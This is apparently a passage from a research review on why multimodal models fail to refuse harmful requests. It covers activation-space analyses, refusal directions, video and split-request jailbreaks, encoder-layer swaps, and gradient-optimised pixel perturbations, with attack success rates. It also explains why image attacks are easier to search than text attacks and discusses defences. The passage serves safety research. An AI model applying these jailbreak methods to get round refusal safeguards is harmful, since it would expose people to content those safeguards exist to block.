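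Difficulty understanding images probably doesn't fully explain why these attacks succeed. Printed words are usually easier to interpret than a generated scene, so if understanding the image were the main problem, models should refuse harmful requests more often when the words are written in the image. But in the illegal-activity category, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate was 70.3% with the harmful words written in an image, compared with 25.1% with generated scenes and 10.2% with plain text.

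### Evidence that the model registers the harm

Wei and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping the typed request openly harmful. They compared 7,290 harmful inputs from HADES and MM-SafetyBench with 3,000 harmless ones from LLaVA's training conversations. They divided the harmful inputs into those the model refused and those it answered. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

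The harmful requests that the models answered remained distinct from harmless inputs in the models' activations, which suggests that the image did not make them look harmless. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first principal component separated harmless from harmful inputs, and the second separated refused harmful inputs from answered ones. Because a two-dimensional plot can mislead, the team also measured distances in the full activation space. Answered harmful inputs clustered around their own average, and both other groups lay substantially further from it. Linear probes sorted the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers, and the other two models gave similar results.

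The answers often contained warnings that the requested act was illegal, harmful or unethical. Warnings also appeared when the typed text was harmless and only the image conveyed the harm.

The normalised projection of the image-induced shift onto the compliance direction was usually above 0.3 for answered harmful requests and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. The direction did not depend much on the data. The team calculated nine versions from three datasets and three kinds of image, and every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.7 at layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the middle and deep layers, an activation's position along the direction also distinguished refused from answered requests well, whether the harmful content was in the text or only in the image.

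In one comparison, the researchers kept the typed request the same and ranked the five generated pictures that HADES supplies for it by how closely they matched the text. Closer matches produced larger projections and more successful attacks. A more relevant picture gives the model more evidence of harm, so if the model failed only because it lacked that evidence, it should have refused more often when the match was closer.

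In LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving activations along the compliance direction changed whether the model refused, while moving them along a random direction had little effect. This is good evidence that the compliance direction matters for refusal, but it does not show that the model still recognises the harm. If recognition had failed, the compliance direction would be $-(a+b)$, and moving along it should also change refusal.

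### Other reasons for the three groups

The separation between harmful and harmless inputs may partly reflect where the inputs came from. The harmless questions concerned everyday photographs, while the harmful requests came with generated scenes, pictures of writing, or both, so a probe could separate them by the style of the image or the wording of the question. The earlier study controlled for this better, because Zou and colleagues also made versions of their harmless inputs with writing in the image.

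The separation between refused and answered requests has a different weakness. Wei and colleagues based the labels on the replies, and the final layers have to represent how a reply begins. Refusals often begin with "I'm sorry", instructions with "To", and descriptions of a photograph with "The". A probe in a deep layer could therefore identify all three groups from the first word the model is about to produce, without any information about harm. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search for a similar reason. Layer 19 of 32 is less affected, but a model may have begun selecting its first word by then.

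The subject of the request could also contribute. MM-SafetyBench includes requests for financial, legal and health advice, which models often answer even without an image. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 97.0% of the financial requests as plain text. If the answered group contains many of these advice requests and the refused group contains more requests about crime, the groups also differ in subject and severity. Compliance directions from different datasets agree, however, so subject is unlikely to be the full explanation.

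Warnings are even weaker evidence. Wei and colleagues found them by searching for phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", which need not express concern about harm. In a sample answer they print, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection as well as a reminder about ethics. They took most of the phrases from keyword lists that earlier studies, including the one by Zou and colleagues, had used to detect refusals. An answer that helped but called the act illegal may therefore have counted as a refusal in Zou and colleagues' study and as an answer with a warning in Wei and colleagues' study.

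Even a genuine warning may not show that the model recognised the harm before it replied. In the sample answer, the clearest warning comes at the end, after a list of harmful instructions. By then the backbone has received those instructions as text, the format in which it detects harm best, so a model that missed the harm in the input could have noticed it in its own answer. A warning in the first sentence would be better evidence that it recognised the harm beforehand, and so would a harm signal measured before the model wrote anything.

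### Typed harm and pictured harm

The two explanations were tested on different inputs, so each could be right for the inputs used to test it. A model would have to lose information it already had to miss harm in typed text, but it may never have had that information if the harm is only in the image.

Wei and colleagues tested both cases with the same kind of image, a generated scene with the harmful words written in it. The table shows the attack success rates without any defence.

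| Model | HADES, harm typed | HADES, harm only in the image | MM-SafetyBench, harm typed | MM-SafetyBench, harm only in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% | 67.0% | 81.4% | 67.2% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% | 66.8% | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% | 67.7% | 73.1% | 47.7% |

In five of the six comparisons, the attack succeeded more often when the harm was also in the typed text. This counts against failed recognition as the explanation, because harm stated openly should be easier to recognise. But part of the difference may come from models misreading the image. A reply normally has to contain something harmful to count as a success in this study, so irrelevant answers to misread images would lower the success rate when the harm was only in the image.

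Newer models refuse much more reliably when the harm is stated in the text. In the same HADES test with harmful text, attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time against Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% against Qwen3-VL-8B. But Qwen3-VL refused far fewer harmful HADES images when D'Incà and colleagues replaced the harmful text with a neutral question. So for recent models, the more pressing question is whether they recognise harm that only the image conveys.

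### Harmful videos with harmless questions

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined this question for video. They tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,020 harmful videos from three benchmarks, showing each model eight frames per video. Every video had a harmful question and a harmless one on the same topic. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Input | Harmful answers | Refusals |
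|---|---|---|
| Harmful question alone | 14.2% | 77.0% |
| Harmful video with harmful question | 35.8% | 53.1% |
| Harmful video with harmless question | 48.3% | 14.2% |
| Harmless question alone | 12.4% | 41.5% |

Adding the video to a harmful question reduced refusals, much as images do. Pairing the video with a harmless question instead reduced refusals further, and in five of the six models this pairing produced the most harmful answers.

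The team tested whether the models had understood the videos by asking them to describe the setting, any visible weapon, physical contact and the number of people. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 96%, but much of what the models had to describe has little to do with harm. A model can correctly report that a scene is outdoors and contains two people without recognising what is wrong with it. The models that described the videos most accurately were not consistently the safest, although six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

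In a more relevant check, the researchers asked each model about the harmful intent in each of 300 videos and compared the replies with reference explanations. Of the 1,800 replies, 1,619 (89.9%) matched at least partly, and no model scored below 82%. So the models could usually identify at least some of the harmful intent when asked about it.

A model that can recognise harm when asked about it may still not do so during an ordinary reply. A question about harmful intent prompts the model to look for harm, while a harmless question about the same video may not. The model might represent the harm only if the task calls for it. In that case, the failure would fall between missing the harm altogether and recognising it without refusing.

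The models' activations do not show clearly whether they failed to recognise the harm or recognised it without refusing. Zhang and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from text-only inputs and images with text, then projected the activations for video inputs onto it. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless question scored lower than a harmful question alone. In four models, it scored higher than the harmless question alone, so the video seemed to activate some of the refusal signal. The harmless question alone is a poor baseline for the other two, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They refused 91.3% and 57.2% of these questions, presumably because the questions asked about a missing video.

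The refused examples used to find the direction were probably mostly harmful, so a low score could mean that the model recognised harm weakly or that it responded weakly to harm it recognised. A higher score also does not always mean more refusals. In InternVL3.5-8B, adding a harmful video to a harmful question raised the average score from 3.7 to 30.2, but refusals fell from 82.7% to 53.1%. The direction separates refused from answered inputs well when they share a format, but it may be less useful for comparing formats.

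The team then told the models to summarise the visual evidence before making a safety decision. The rate of harmful answers to harmful videos paired with harmless questions fell from 48.3% to 0.8%. Either explanation could account for this drop. Writing a summary could help a model notice the harm, or it could put harm the model had already noticed into text, which triggers refusal more reliably. The test contained only harmful videos, so it does not show how often the instruction makes models refuse harmless ones.

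### Harm signals in attacked text models

Research on text models shows that an attack can succeed without erasing every internal sign that a request is harmful. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared harmful requests that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B refused with jailbroken versions of the same requests that the models answered. About 10,000 attempts produced only 378 such pairs on Llama-2 and 176 on Llama-3.

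Some attention heads, mostly in the first few layers, contributed to the refusal direction for the plain request but much less under attack. Weakening a small number of these heads made both Llama-2 and Llama-3 answer most of the requests they had refused. Weakening the same number of random heads had much less effect. Other heads, mainly in the middle layers, became more active under attack. A larger group, 43 heads in Llama-2 and 80 in Llama-3, responded to harmful requests in much the same way with or without the attack.

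The average strength of the signal in the middle layers fell from 0.397 to 0.222 in Llama-2 (about 56% of its original value) and from 0.0086 to 0.0062 in Llama-3 (about 72%). These percentages may overstate how much of the harm signal remained, because the average ignores sign and so counts a head that pushes against refusal as much as one that pushes towards it.

The heads that became more active are also less informative than they seem. Yin and colleagues traced the increase to the words the attack had added. These heads responded to the words of the harmful request about as strongly as the heads the attack suppressed, so they may have been detecting the attack rather than the harm. The larger group of heads that responded much the same with and without an attack is better evidence that the model still recognises what the user wants.

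All of these measurements use a direction that mixes harmfulness with refusal, whereas Zhao and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each. Adding an image to a harmful typed request may resemble the attacks that suppressed only the refusal signal in their tests. Moving the harmful content into the image may be closer to the persuasive rewordings that weakened both signals, but text-only experiments cannot confirm either comparison.

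### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment has to measure harm and refusal separately in the same model, on requests that differ only in whether they are harmful. Suppose again that the model must refuse recipes for cake but may give recipes for salad. Researchers would present each pair of requests in four formats:

- "Give me a recipe for lemon cake" as text, paired with the same request for a salad.
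- The same text with a photograph of a park bench.
- "How do I make this?" with a photograph of the cake or the salad.
- "How do I make this?" with a written description in place of the photograph.

The written description shows how much of any effect comes from splitting and rewording the request. The researchers would also ask the model separately what each photograph contains, and leave out the ones it can't read.

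Next they would calculate the two directions from text alone, using all four combinations of harm and outcome. Let $\mu_{HR}$ and $\mu_{HA}$ be the average activations for refused and answered harmful requests, and $\mu_{0R}$ and $\mu_{0A}$ those for refused and answered harmless ones. Then

$$\hat a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{HR}-\mu_{0R})+(\mu_{HA}-\mu_{0A})\right]$$

$$\hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{HR}-\mu_{HA})+(\mu_{0R}-\mu_{0A})\right]$$

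The differences in the first formula are between requests with the same outcome, so the effect of the model's upcoming first word largely cancels, while those in the second are between requests that are, in principle, equally harmful. If $\hat a$ still has a component along $\hat b$, the researchers would remove it.

They would then select the harmful requests that the model refuses as text but answers in one of the other formats $f$. For these they would calculate how much of the harm signal survives:

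$$D = \frac{\hat a \cdot \left[h_f(\text{cake}) - h_f(\text{salad})\right]}{\hat a \cdot \left[h_{\text{text}}(\text{cake}) - h_{\text{text}}(\text{salad})\right]}$$

Subtracting the salad request in the same format removes the shift that any image causes. A value of 1 means the full harm signal remains, and 0 means it has disappeared. The measurements should come from several layers, including some well before the model selects its first word, since only those early layers can show what it detected beforehand.

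Finally, the researchers would restore the harm signal to its level in text in one run, and restore the refusal signal in another.

| | Failed recognition | Recognition without refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving harm signal $D$ | close to 0 | close to 1 |
| Restoring the harm signal | the model refuses the cake recipe | little change, since the signal is already there |
| Restoring the refusal signal | the model refuses the cake recipe | the model refuses the cake recipe |

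Only the first two rows distinguish the explanations. Random directions and the salad requests would be controls. An intermediate $D$ would mean that the image weakens both signals. The bench and the cake photograph could well give different values of $D$, in which case each explanation would apply to a different kind of input.

Finding enough examples may be the hardest part. The formulas for $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ need cases where the model refuses harmless text and cases where it answers openly harmful text, and well-trained models rarely do either. The bench test also needs harmful requests that the model answers once the input includes a picture. At an attack success rate of 2.4%, Qwen3-VL-8B would provide about 18 such requests from 750 HADES inputs, while LLaVA-1.5-7B would provide more than 600.

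## The layers and output positions at which refusal is lost

An image passes through the image encoder, the projector and every layer of the backbone before it can influence the first word of a reply. Researchers who have traced refusal along this path have described its failure as image activations misaligned with text, a refusal signal that comes late, or one that shrinks. These could be three descriptions of the same failure, or separate failures in different models.

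### Unfamiliar vectors from the image encoder

LLaVA-1.5 takes its visual tokens from the second-to-last layer of a 24-layer image encoder, and its developers trained the projector and the backbone on the output of that layer alone. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, instead took the output of another encoder layer $l$ and sent it through the same projector $P$:

$$H_v = P\left(E^{(l)}(\text{image})\right)$$

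All encoder layers produce vectors of the same length, so the model still runs and usually writes coherent replies. The tests combined openly harmful typed requests with harmless photographs. The attack success rate in the table is the share of replies that the safety classifier Llama Guard classified as harmful. The last column gives the model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures.

| Encoder layers (averaged) | Attack success, 100 hand-made pairs | Attack success, AdvBench with everyday photographs | Attack success, JailbreakV-28K requests | Accuracy on picture questions |
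|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 75.38% | 83.33% | 53.79% | 24.80% |
| 9 to 16 | 70.00% | 53.53% | 49.33% | 47.25% |
| 17 to 24 | 48.50% | 51.20% | 48.62% | 74.14% |

The last row includes the layer that LLaVA-1.5 normally uses, so it is not a clean baseline, and the unmodified model may refuse more often than that row indicates.

Bachu and colleagues suggest that the backbone learned to refuse with one kind of visual token in its input, and that features from an earlier encoder layer are unlike any it was trained on. This fits better than their other explanation, that harmful information is unevenly distributed across the encoder's layers, because the photographs were harmless and the encoder had no harmful content to pass on. Features from layers 1 to 8 gave the backbone little information about the picture, yet they made it more likely to answer a harmful request, even though the full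 request was in its input. Blank images also weaken refusal in this model.

The figures for the early layers are high partly because the judge, Llama Guard, can label a reply harmful when it merely agrees to help. A reward model trained on human preferences gave one such reply a slightly positive score and a detailed harmful answer a clearly negative one. On the hand-made pairs, the reward model's average score was 0.57 for early layers and −0.52 for late ones. The early layers seem to produce more agreement but less usable harmful content than the late ones.

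The team then trained the backbone to refuse when it received features from the intermediate layers, keeping the encoder and projector fixed. The average attack success rate fell from 50.58% to 10.50% on the JailbreakV-28K requests and from 62.68% to 42.42% on AdvBench, while accuracy on questions about images barely changed. This training did not change the visual tokens, so at least part of the failure came from how the backbone responded to them.

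The experiment shows how fragile the backbone's refusal is, but it does not explain how everyday jailbreaks work, because ordinary users cannot choose the encoder layer. The result also does not apply directly to models such as Qwen3-VL, because their developers trained them on features from several encoder depths.

### The layers where an apology forms

Xu and colleagues looked for the layers in the backbone that make the model refuse harmful text, then asked whether images fail to trigger refusal at the same layers. They tested LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat with the same captions and photographs they had used to measure the gap between text and images.

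They began with captions that the models refused, and read every layer through the output vocabulary, as in the logit lens. For each word $w$ they calculated how much its probability changed from one layer to the next:

$$D_j(w) = \log \frac{P_j(w)}{P_{j-1}(w)}$$

In their account, the layer that activates the safety mechanism is the first one at which a word such as "sorry" rises more than any other word in the vocabulary.

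This measure detects an apology very early. Suppose that between two layers the probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.01% to 1%, and the probability of "The" rises from 20% to 60%. The change is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ for "Sorry" and $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ for "The", so the method selects this layer even though "The" is still 60 times as likely. Xu and colleagues also instructed the model to apologise if the input was toxic, so this step locates where the model starts to prepare an apology it has been told to give. Without that instruction, the model may start to refuse at a different layer.

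Next they measured the share of the last token's attention that went to the harmful words in the caption, which GPT-4o had marked. This share peaked at about the same layers. To test whether this correlation was causal, they blocked attention to the harmful words, five layers at a time. Blocking it at the layers they had already identified led to the fewest safe replies.

The blocking experiment is good evidence that refusal of harmful text depends on information that moves out of the harmful words at those layers. It doesn't show that the layers specialise in safety, because the last token may collect the main content of any request there. If so, blocking information from the words "lemon cake" in a harmless question would spoil the answer just as much. Repeating the experiment with harmless questions would settle this.

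For images, the team compared the average activation of the visual tokens with the average activation of the words in the caption. At the identified layers, the cosine similarity between the two was well below the similarity that CLIP, a separate model, assigned to the same pairs. The comparison with CLIP means little, because the same cosine can indicate different degrees of agreement in two networks. A stronger test was to add the caption's average activation to every visual token at a chosen layer:

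$$I_k' = I_k + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} T_i$$

Here $I_k$ is the activation of visual token $k$, and $T_1$ to $T_m$ are the activations of the caption's words. The models then gave safe replies to harmful images more often, and the improvement was largest at the layers identified from text.

So the backbone can still refuse when the input includes an image, provided that information about the harm reaches those layers in a form that text input would produce. Xu and colleagues conclude that misaligned image activations had prevented refusal. But their result could have a simpler explanation, because adding the caption's activations is much like typing the caption. A model that had failed to detect the knife in a photograph would also refuse once it received the word "knife". The test also used only harmful images, so it can't rule out that text activations of any kind make the model more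 likely to refuse.

### When refusal words peak

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, measured how strongly each layer favours refusal, and compared requests with and without images. They compiled a list of refusal words from replies to harmful requests with images, and extended it with words that ranked in the top five at any layer. The final list $K$ has 20 entries. If $z^{(l)}_w$ is the score that layer $l$ would give to word $w$, their measure is

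$$F_l = \frac{\sum_{w \in K} z^{(l)}_w}{\sqrt{20}\;\lVert z^{(l)} \rVert}$$

This measure is the cosine similarity between the layer's scores for the whole vocabulary and a vector with a 1 for each listed word and a 0 elsewhere. The list contains "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also "criminal", "deadly" and "illegal", so a high value may mean that the model is about to refuse, or only that its activations reflect a harmful subject.

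To find the layers that respond most to harm, the team subtracted the average for six harmless inputs from the average for six harmful ones. The difference grew in the middle layers and shrank towards the final layers. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it exceeded its final value in layers 16 to 29.

Scaling up the weights of those layers by 10% increased the number of harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model rejected from 33 to 47, and scaling them up by 20% increased it to 49. The layers evidently affect refusal, but the team reports no scaling of other layers, so the result doesn't show that these matter more.

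The comparison between text and images covers four kinds of harmful request:

| Request | Refusal score across layers |
|---|---|
| Direct, text only | strong |
| Direct, with a matching generated picture | strong |
| Indirect, text only | weaker, with a later peak |
| Indirect, with a generated picture | weaker, with the latest peak |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that images delay refusal, but the curves support this only for indirect requests. Indirect wording alone weakened and delayed the refusal signal, and adding an image delayed it further. When the request was direct, the signal stayed strong even with an image.

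The team also reports that a later peak correlates strongly with a higher attack success rate, but they give no coefficient, and four kinds of request is a small sample for establishing a correlation.

Their explanation is that the model must first combine the picture and the words into the equivalent of a direct request, which leaves fewer layers for refusal. In the cake example, it would have to turn "How do I make this?" and the photograph into a request for a cake recipe before it could refuse. This is plausible. To test it, researchers would have to check whether "cake" becomes readable at the last token before the refusal signal rises, and whether both happen later than for the typed request.

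### A shorter refusal vector

Wang and colleagues tracked refusal across the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B using the requests from AdvBench-Omni. At each layer $l$, they recorded a request's position $p_l$ on a scale where the average harmless typed request is at 0 and the average harmful one is at 1. One unit on this scale is therefore the length of $v_{\text{text}}$, the vector between those averages.

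Harmful requests contained entirely in an image, a video or a recording stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Requests split between typed text and another format rose to about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped abruptly and recovered only to about 0.7. The team calls this *mid-layer dissolution*.

The name suggests that the signal disappears, but the measure cannot show that, because its scale changes from layer to layer. These invented figures show what could happen:

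| | Layer 12 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from harmless to harmful text | 2 | 10 |
| Distance of a split request from harmless text, along the same direction | 1.9 | 6 |
| Position $p_l$ | 0.95 | 0.6 |

The split request's signal has tripled, but its position has fallen because the signal for typed text grew faster. The actual drop may have the same cause, or the signal itself may have shrunk. Plotting the distances without dividing by the length of $v_{\text{text}}$ would show which.

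The team also compared the length of the refusal direction for each format $f$, written here as $v_f$, with the length of the text vector:

$$\rho_f = \frac{\lVert v_f \rVert}{\lVert v_{\text{text}} \rVert}$$

The ratio was 0.948 for requests written out in an image, 1.007 for speech and 0.853 for video. For split requests it was between 0.45 and 0.72. The vectors for split requests also pointed in a somewhat different direction, with a cosine of 0.73 to 0.86. Both changes reduce how far $v_f$ extends along the text vector, and a logarithm separates them:

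$$\log(\rho_f \cos\theta_f) = \log \rho_f + \log \cos\theta_f$$

Length accounted for 88.3% of the variance in this quantity and direction for 9.8%. These percentages describe differences between formats, not how much each factor contributes to the loss of signal within one format. The ranges of length ratios and cosines give rough limits on length's share of that loss, measured on a logarithmic scale. Length would account for 51% of it with a ratio of 0.72 and a cosine of 0.73, and 84% with a ratio of 0.45 and a cosine of 0.86. Shortening is therefore the larger factor however the ratios and cosines are paired, but direction could account for considerably more of the loss than 9.8%.

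A shorter average vector could mean that every request has a weaker signal, or that some requests keep the full signal and others lose it entirely. In the second case, the length ratio should be close to the share of split requests that the model refused, which was 74% to 84%. The measured ratios are lower, so the signal was probably weaker even in many requests that the model still refused.

The lengths also reveal something about harmless requests. If $s_f$ is the position of the average harmless request in format $f$, the average harmful one in the same format has the position

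$$\bar p_f = \rho_f \cos\theta_f + s_f$$

For a split request, $\rho_f \cos\theta_f$ is at most $0.72 \times 0.86 \approx 0.62$, yet the curves settle at about 0.7. If both measurements come from the same layers, $s_f$ must be positive, so splitting a harmless request moves it towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues likewise found that harmless images project positively onto a refusal direction derived from text.

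Behavioural results partly support this. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B accepted 88.8% of harmless requests split between text and an image, but about 98% of those split between text and sound or video. With images, the model therefore seems to find it harder to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just being more willing to answer in general.

The image itself may not be what shortens the vectors, since those for requests written out in full in an image kept almost their whole length. The shorter vectors all come from requests in which one word arrives separately from the rest, and splitting a request this way might have the same effect if both parts were text.

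### One failure or several

The three descriptions come from different measurements on different inputs.

| Description | Study | Measure | Models | Inputs with weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | Xu and colleagues | similarity of average image and caption activations | LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL-Chat | harmful photographs |
| Late | Jiang and colleagues | layer at which refusal words peak | older open models, including LLaVA-1.6-7B | indirect requests, especially with generated pictures |
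| Shrunken | Wang and colleagues | length of the difference between harmful and harmless inputs | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | requests split between text and another format |

If an image makes the refusal signal grow more slowly across layers, the signal could look both delayed and weakened. Suppose the signal starts from zero at layer 10 and grows by 1 per layer for a typed request, but by only 0.5 when the same request comes with an image. A researcher who records when the signal reaches a strength of 4 will call it late with the image, because it gets there at layer 18 instead of layer 14. Another who measures its strength at layer 14 will find that it is half as strong with the image.

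But the published curves don't match this simple picture. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the signal for split requests is nearly as strong as for text until layer 12, then falls below it. Jiang and colleagues found a signal that is weak in the early and middle layers and peaks late. The results may differ because the models do, or because the measures do. The logit lens can miss early signals, which would make refusal seem to begin in a later layer than it does.

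The vector that Wang and colleagues use mixes harmfulness with refusal, and the mixture may change with depth. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-2's activations grouped by refusal only in later layers. If the same holds for Qwen, the high position at layer 12 could mean that the model has detected the harm, and the later drop could mean that this did not lead to a refusal. However, one direction can't separate the two signals.

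Misalignment could cause both late and shrunken signals, since visual tokens that differ from text may pass on less information about harm. But low overall similarity to text does not reliably go with weak refusal. Wang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the activations of split requests and those of the original text. It dipped to about 0.80 between layers 5 and 17 and recovered to about 0.90 in deeper layers. The refusal position did nearly the opposite, peaking at layer 12, where similarity was low, and staying near 0.7 after similarity had recovered.

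Overall similarity probably depends more on subject and format than on refusal, so it can be high even when the small part that matters for refusal is weak. This also limits what Xu and colleagues can conclude from their similarity measurements.

Misalignment may still affect photographs, even though it doesn't affect pictures of writing. When Wang and colleagues replaced the writing with generated scenes, similarity to the text fell from about 0.7 to 0.6 between layers 15 and 27. But a generated scene can also lose part of the request's meaning, which would have a similar effect on the activations.

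The evidence points to at least two problems. Information about harm in a photograph may reach the refusal layers poorly, as Xu and colleagues propose, and indirect or divided wording weakens refusal even when the model can read every part. The second problem also occurs without images. Researchers could test whether the two share a cause by taking all three measurements on the same requests in one model. If misalignment is the common cause, the requests with the least similar activations should also have the latest and weakest refusal signals, and correcting the activations in an early layer should improve all three.

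### The first words of the reply

Changes in the layers affect refusal through the first few words of the response. Those words matter so much partly because supervised refusal training teaches refusals token by token. After "I'm sorry, but I", the word "can't" is likely whatever the user asked, so the model needs the request mainly to choose the opening and can predict much of the rest from the words it has already written. In every such training example, those earlier words belong to a refusal, so this training never teaches the model to stop after it has begun to give instructions.

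Let $p$ be the probability that a reply opens with a refusal, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the model turns back after opening with an answer. The chance that it refuses at some point is

$$P(\text{refusal}) = p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, an image that lowers $p$ from 0.95 to 0.30 lowers the overall chance of refusal from about 95% to 31%, so the finished reply recovers almost none of the loss at the opening. A defence can try to restore $p$, or raise $\varepsilon$ so that a bad opening does less harm.

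To study what happens after a model begins a harmful answer, Tang, Xin and colleagues, in *SafetyReminder*, recorded where safety-related words occur in replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The words clustered at the beginning and the end. When an attack supplied the opening of a compliant reply, more of them appeared at the end. A typical answer gave harmful instructions and then warned that the act was illegal.

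The team calls this *delayed safety awareness*. This delay occurs across the words of the reply, whereas the delay Jiang and colleagues report occurs across the layers that produce a single word, and a model could have either delay without the other.

A warning at the end of a reply is weak evidence that the model's awareness of harm disappeared and returned, because the model may have learned to end advice on dangerous subjects with a caution as a matter of style. Tang and colleagues therefore also plotted activations for 600 paired prompts, in which a harmful and a harmless prompt had similar text but different pictures. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts were distinguishable at the start of the reply but overlapped in the middle.

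Because the text was similar, the early separation probably came from the pictures. This suggests that the models represented something about the harm in them, but it could also reflect a difference in visual style between harmful and harmless pictures. The overlap in the middle is harder to interpret because activations there have to represent the next word of an answer, so a two-dimensional plot may not show information about harm that they still contain.

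### Stopping partway through an answer

Tang and colleagues kept the model's own weights fixed and trained a *soft prompt* to make it refuse even after it had begun a harmful reply. The soft prompt consists of four vectors that take the place of word vectors but correspond to no actual words. Each training example contained a request, the beginning of a reply and the soft prompt. The model had to refuse if the beginning was harmful and otherwise continue as if nothing had been inserted.

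During generation, the system adds the soft prompt after every 16 tokens and runs a classifier on the resulting activation. If the classifier detects harm, the soft prompt stays and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise, the system removes it and the reply continues. The table gives attack success rates, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B, no defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B, soft prompt | Qwen2-VL-7B, no defence | Qwen2-VL-7B, soft prompt |
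|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep (harmful writing in an image) | 74.9% | 2.6% | 26.6% | 0.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 58.2% | 12.7% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Optimised perturbation of an image | 86.6% | 4.4% | 97.4% | 8.0% |
| Average of six tests | 76.1% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 4.7% |

With the soft prompt, the refusal rate on a test of ordinary picture questions rose from 2.3% to 3.7% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.7% to 4.1% in Qwen2-VL, so the prompt did not make the models refuse everything.

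The experiment shows that both models can refuse after a harmful beginning to their reply, without any change to their weights. They may be reacting to harmful instructions in that reply, so the experiment doesn't show that they recognised the harm in the image from the start. Tang and colleagues suggest that harm becomes easier to detect as it appears in the reply. Pairing a harmful image with a reply that has so far said nothing harmful would show how well the model can still recognise harm from the image.

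They also trained soft prompts with only part of the objective, and averaged the attack success rate in LLaVA-1.5-7B over four tests:

| What the training rewarded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 78.4% |
| Activations that the classifier sorts correctly into harmful and harmless | 74.7% |
| Refusing after a harmful beginning and continuing after a harmless one | 19.7% |
| Both | 6.2% |

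Making harmful inputs look harmful to the classifier hardly helped on its own. The model may have detected the harm and still not refused, or, as the team suggests, the soft prompt may have learned to produce the right classifier output without affecting anything the model uses to choose its words. Most of the improvement came from training on refusals that follow a harmful beginning, which ordinary refusal training leaves out.

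## How small optimised changes to pixels can undo refusal

A photograph of an empty park bench has no harmful meaning, even after an attacker makes small, optimised changes to its pixels, and a person may see no difference between the two versions. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, therefore separate these attacks from pictures that contain a harmful scene or harmful writing. A harmful scene affects the model through what it shows, but the altered photograph still shows a bench, so its effect needs another explanation.

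Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on vision-language models in 2023. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini and colleagues) and *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi and colleagues) showed that optimised images could make models write harmful text when the researchers had access to the models' weights. Qi and colleagues' images also made other models' output more toxic, but this fell short of a full jailbreak, according to *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024).

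Wang, Wang and Zhang started from ordinary photographs and limited how much each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change. The table shows attack success rates on harmful requests with no defence in place.

| Photograph | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24.55% | 0.00% |
| Changed by at most 16 | 44.55% | 67.27% |
| Changed by at most 32 | 47.27% | 70.46% |
| Changed by at most 64 | 49.09% | 71.82% |
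| Changed without limit | 53.64% | 76.36% |

No attack on Qwen2-VL succeeded with unchanged photographs. Changing each pixel value by at most 6% of its range made about two thirds succeed. The photographs still showed the same harmless things, so the increase must come from the pixel changes.

### Why pixels are easier to search than words

An attacker who types has to choose from a fixed vocabulary. A calculation might show that refusal would weaken if the vector for "cake" moved slightly in some direction, but usually no word has the resulting vector. Pixel values come in 256 steps, fine enough to treat as continuous, so an attacker can nearly always make small adjustments to an image.

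The model's own mathematics shows which adjustments to make. Let $s$ be a score such as the log-odds that the reply opens with a refusal, and let $x$ be the list of pixel values. The *gradient* $g$ gives the rate at which $s$ changes with each pixel value. By the chain rule,

$$g = \left(\frac{\partial H_v}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial s}{\partial H_v}$$

where $H_v$ stands for the visual tokens. The factor on the right measures how the score responds to the visual tokens, and the one on the left how the visual tokens respond to the pixels. Every step from the pixels through the encoder, the projector and the backbone can be differentiated, so a single calculation gives the sensitivity of the score to all the pixels at once. The same calculation works for text as far back as the word vectors. Exchanging one word for another is a jump, and the gradient predicts its effect less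 reliably.

There are also far more images than short texts. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of up to 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ possible versions, while a colour image 512 pixels square has about $10^{1,900,000}$. Most of those images look like noise, but even a single photograph can be slightly altered in a vast number of ways. If it is 224 pixels square and each colour value may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are about $10^{185,000}$ variants.

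### A linear example

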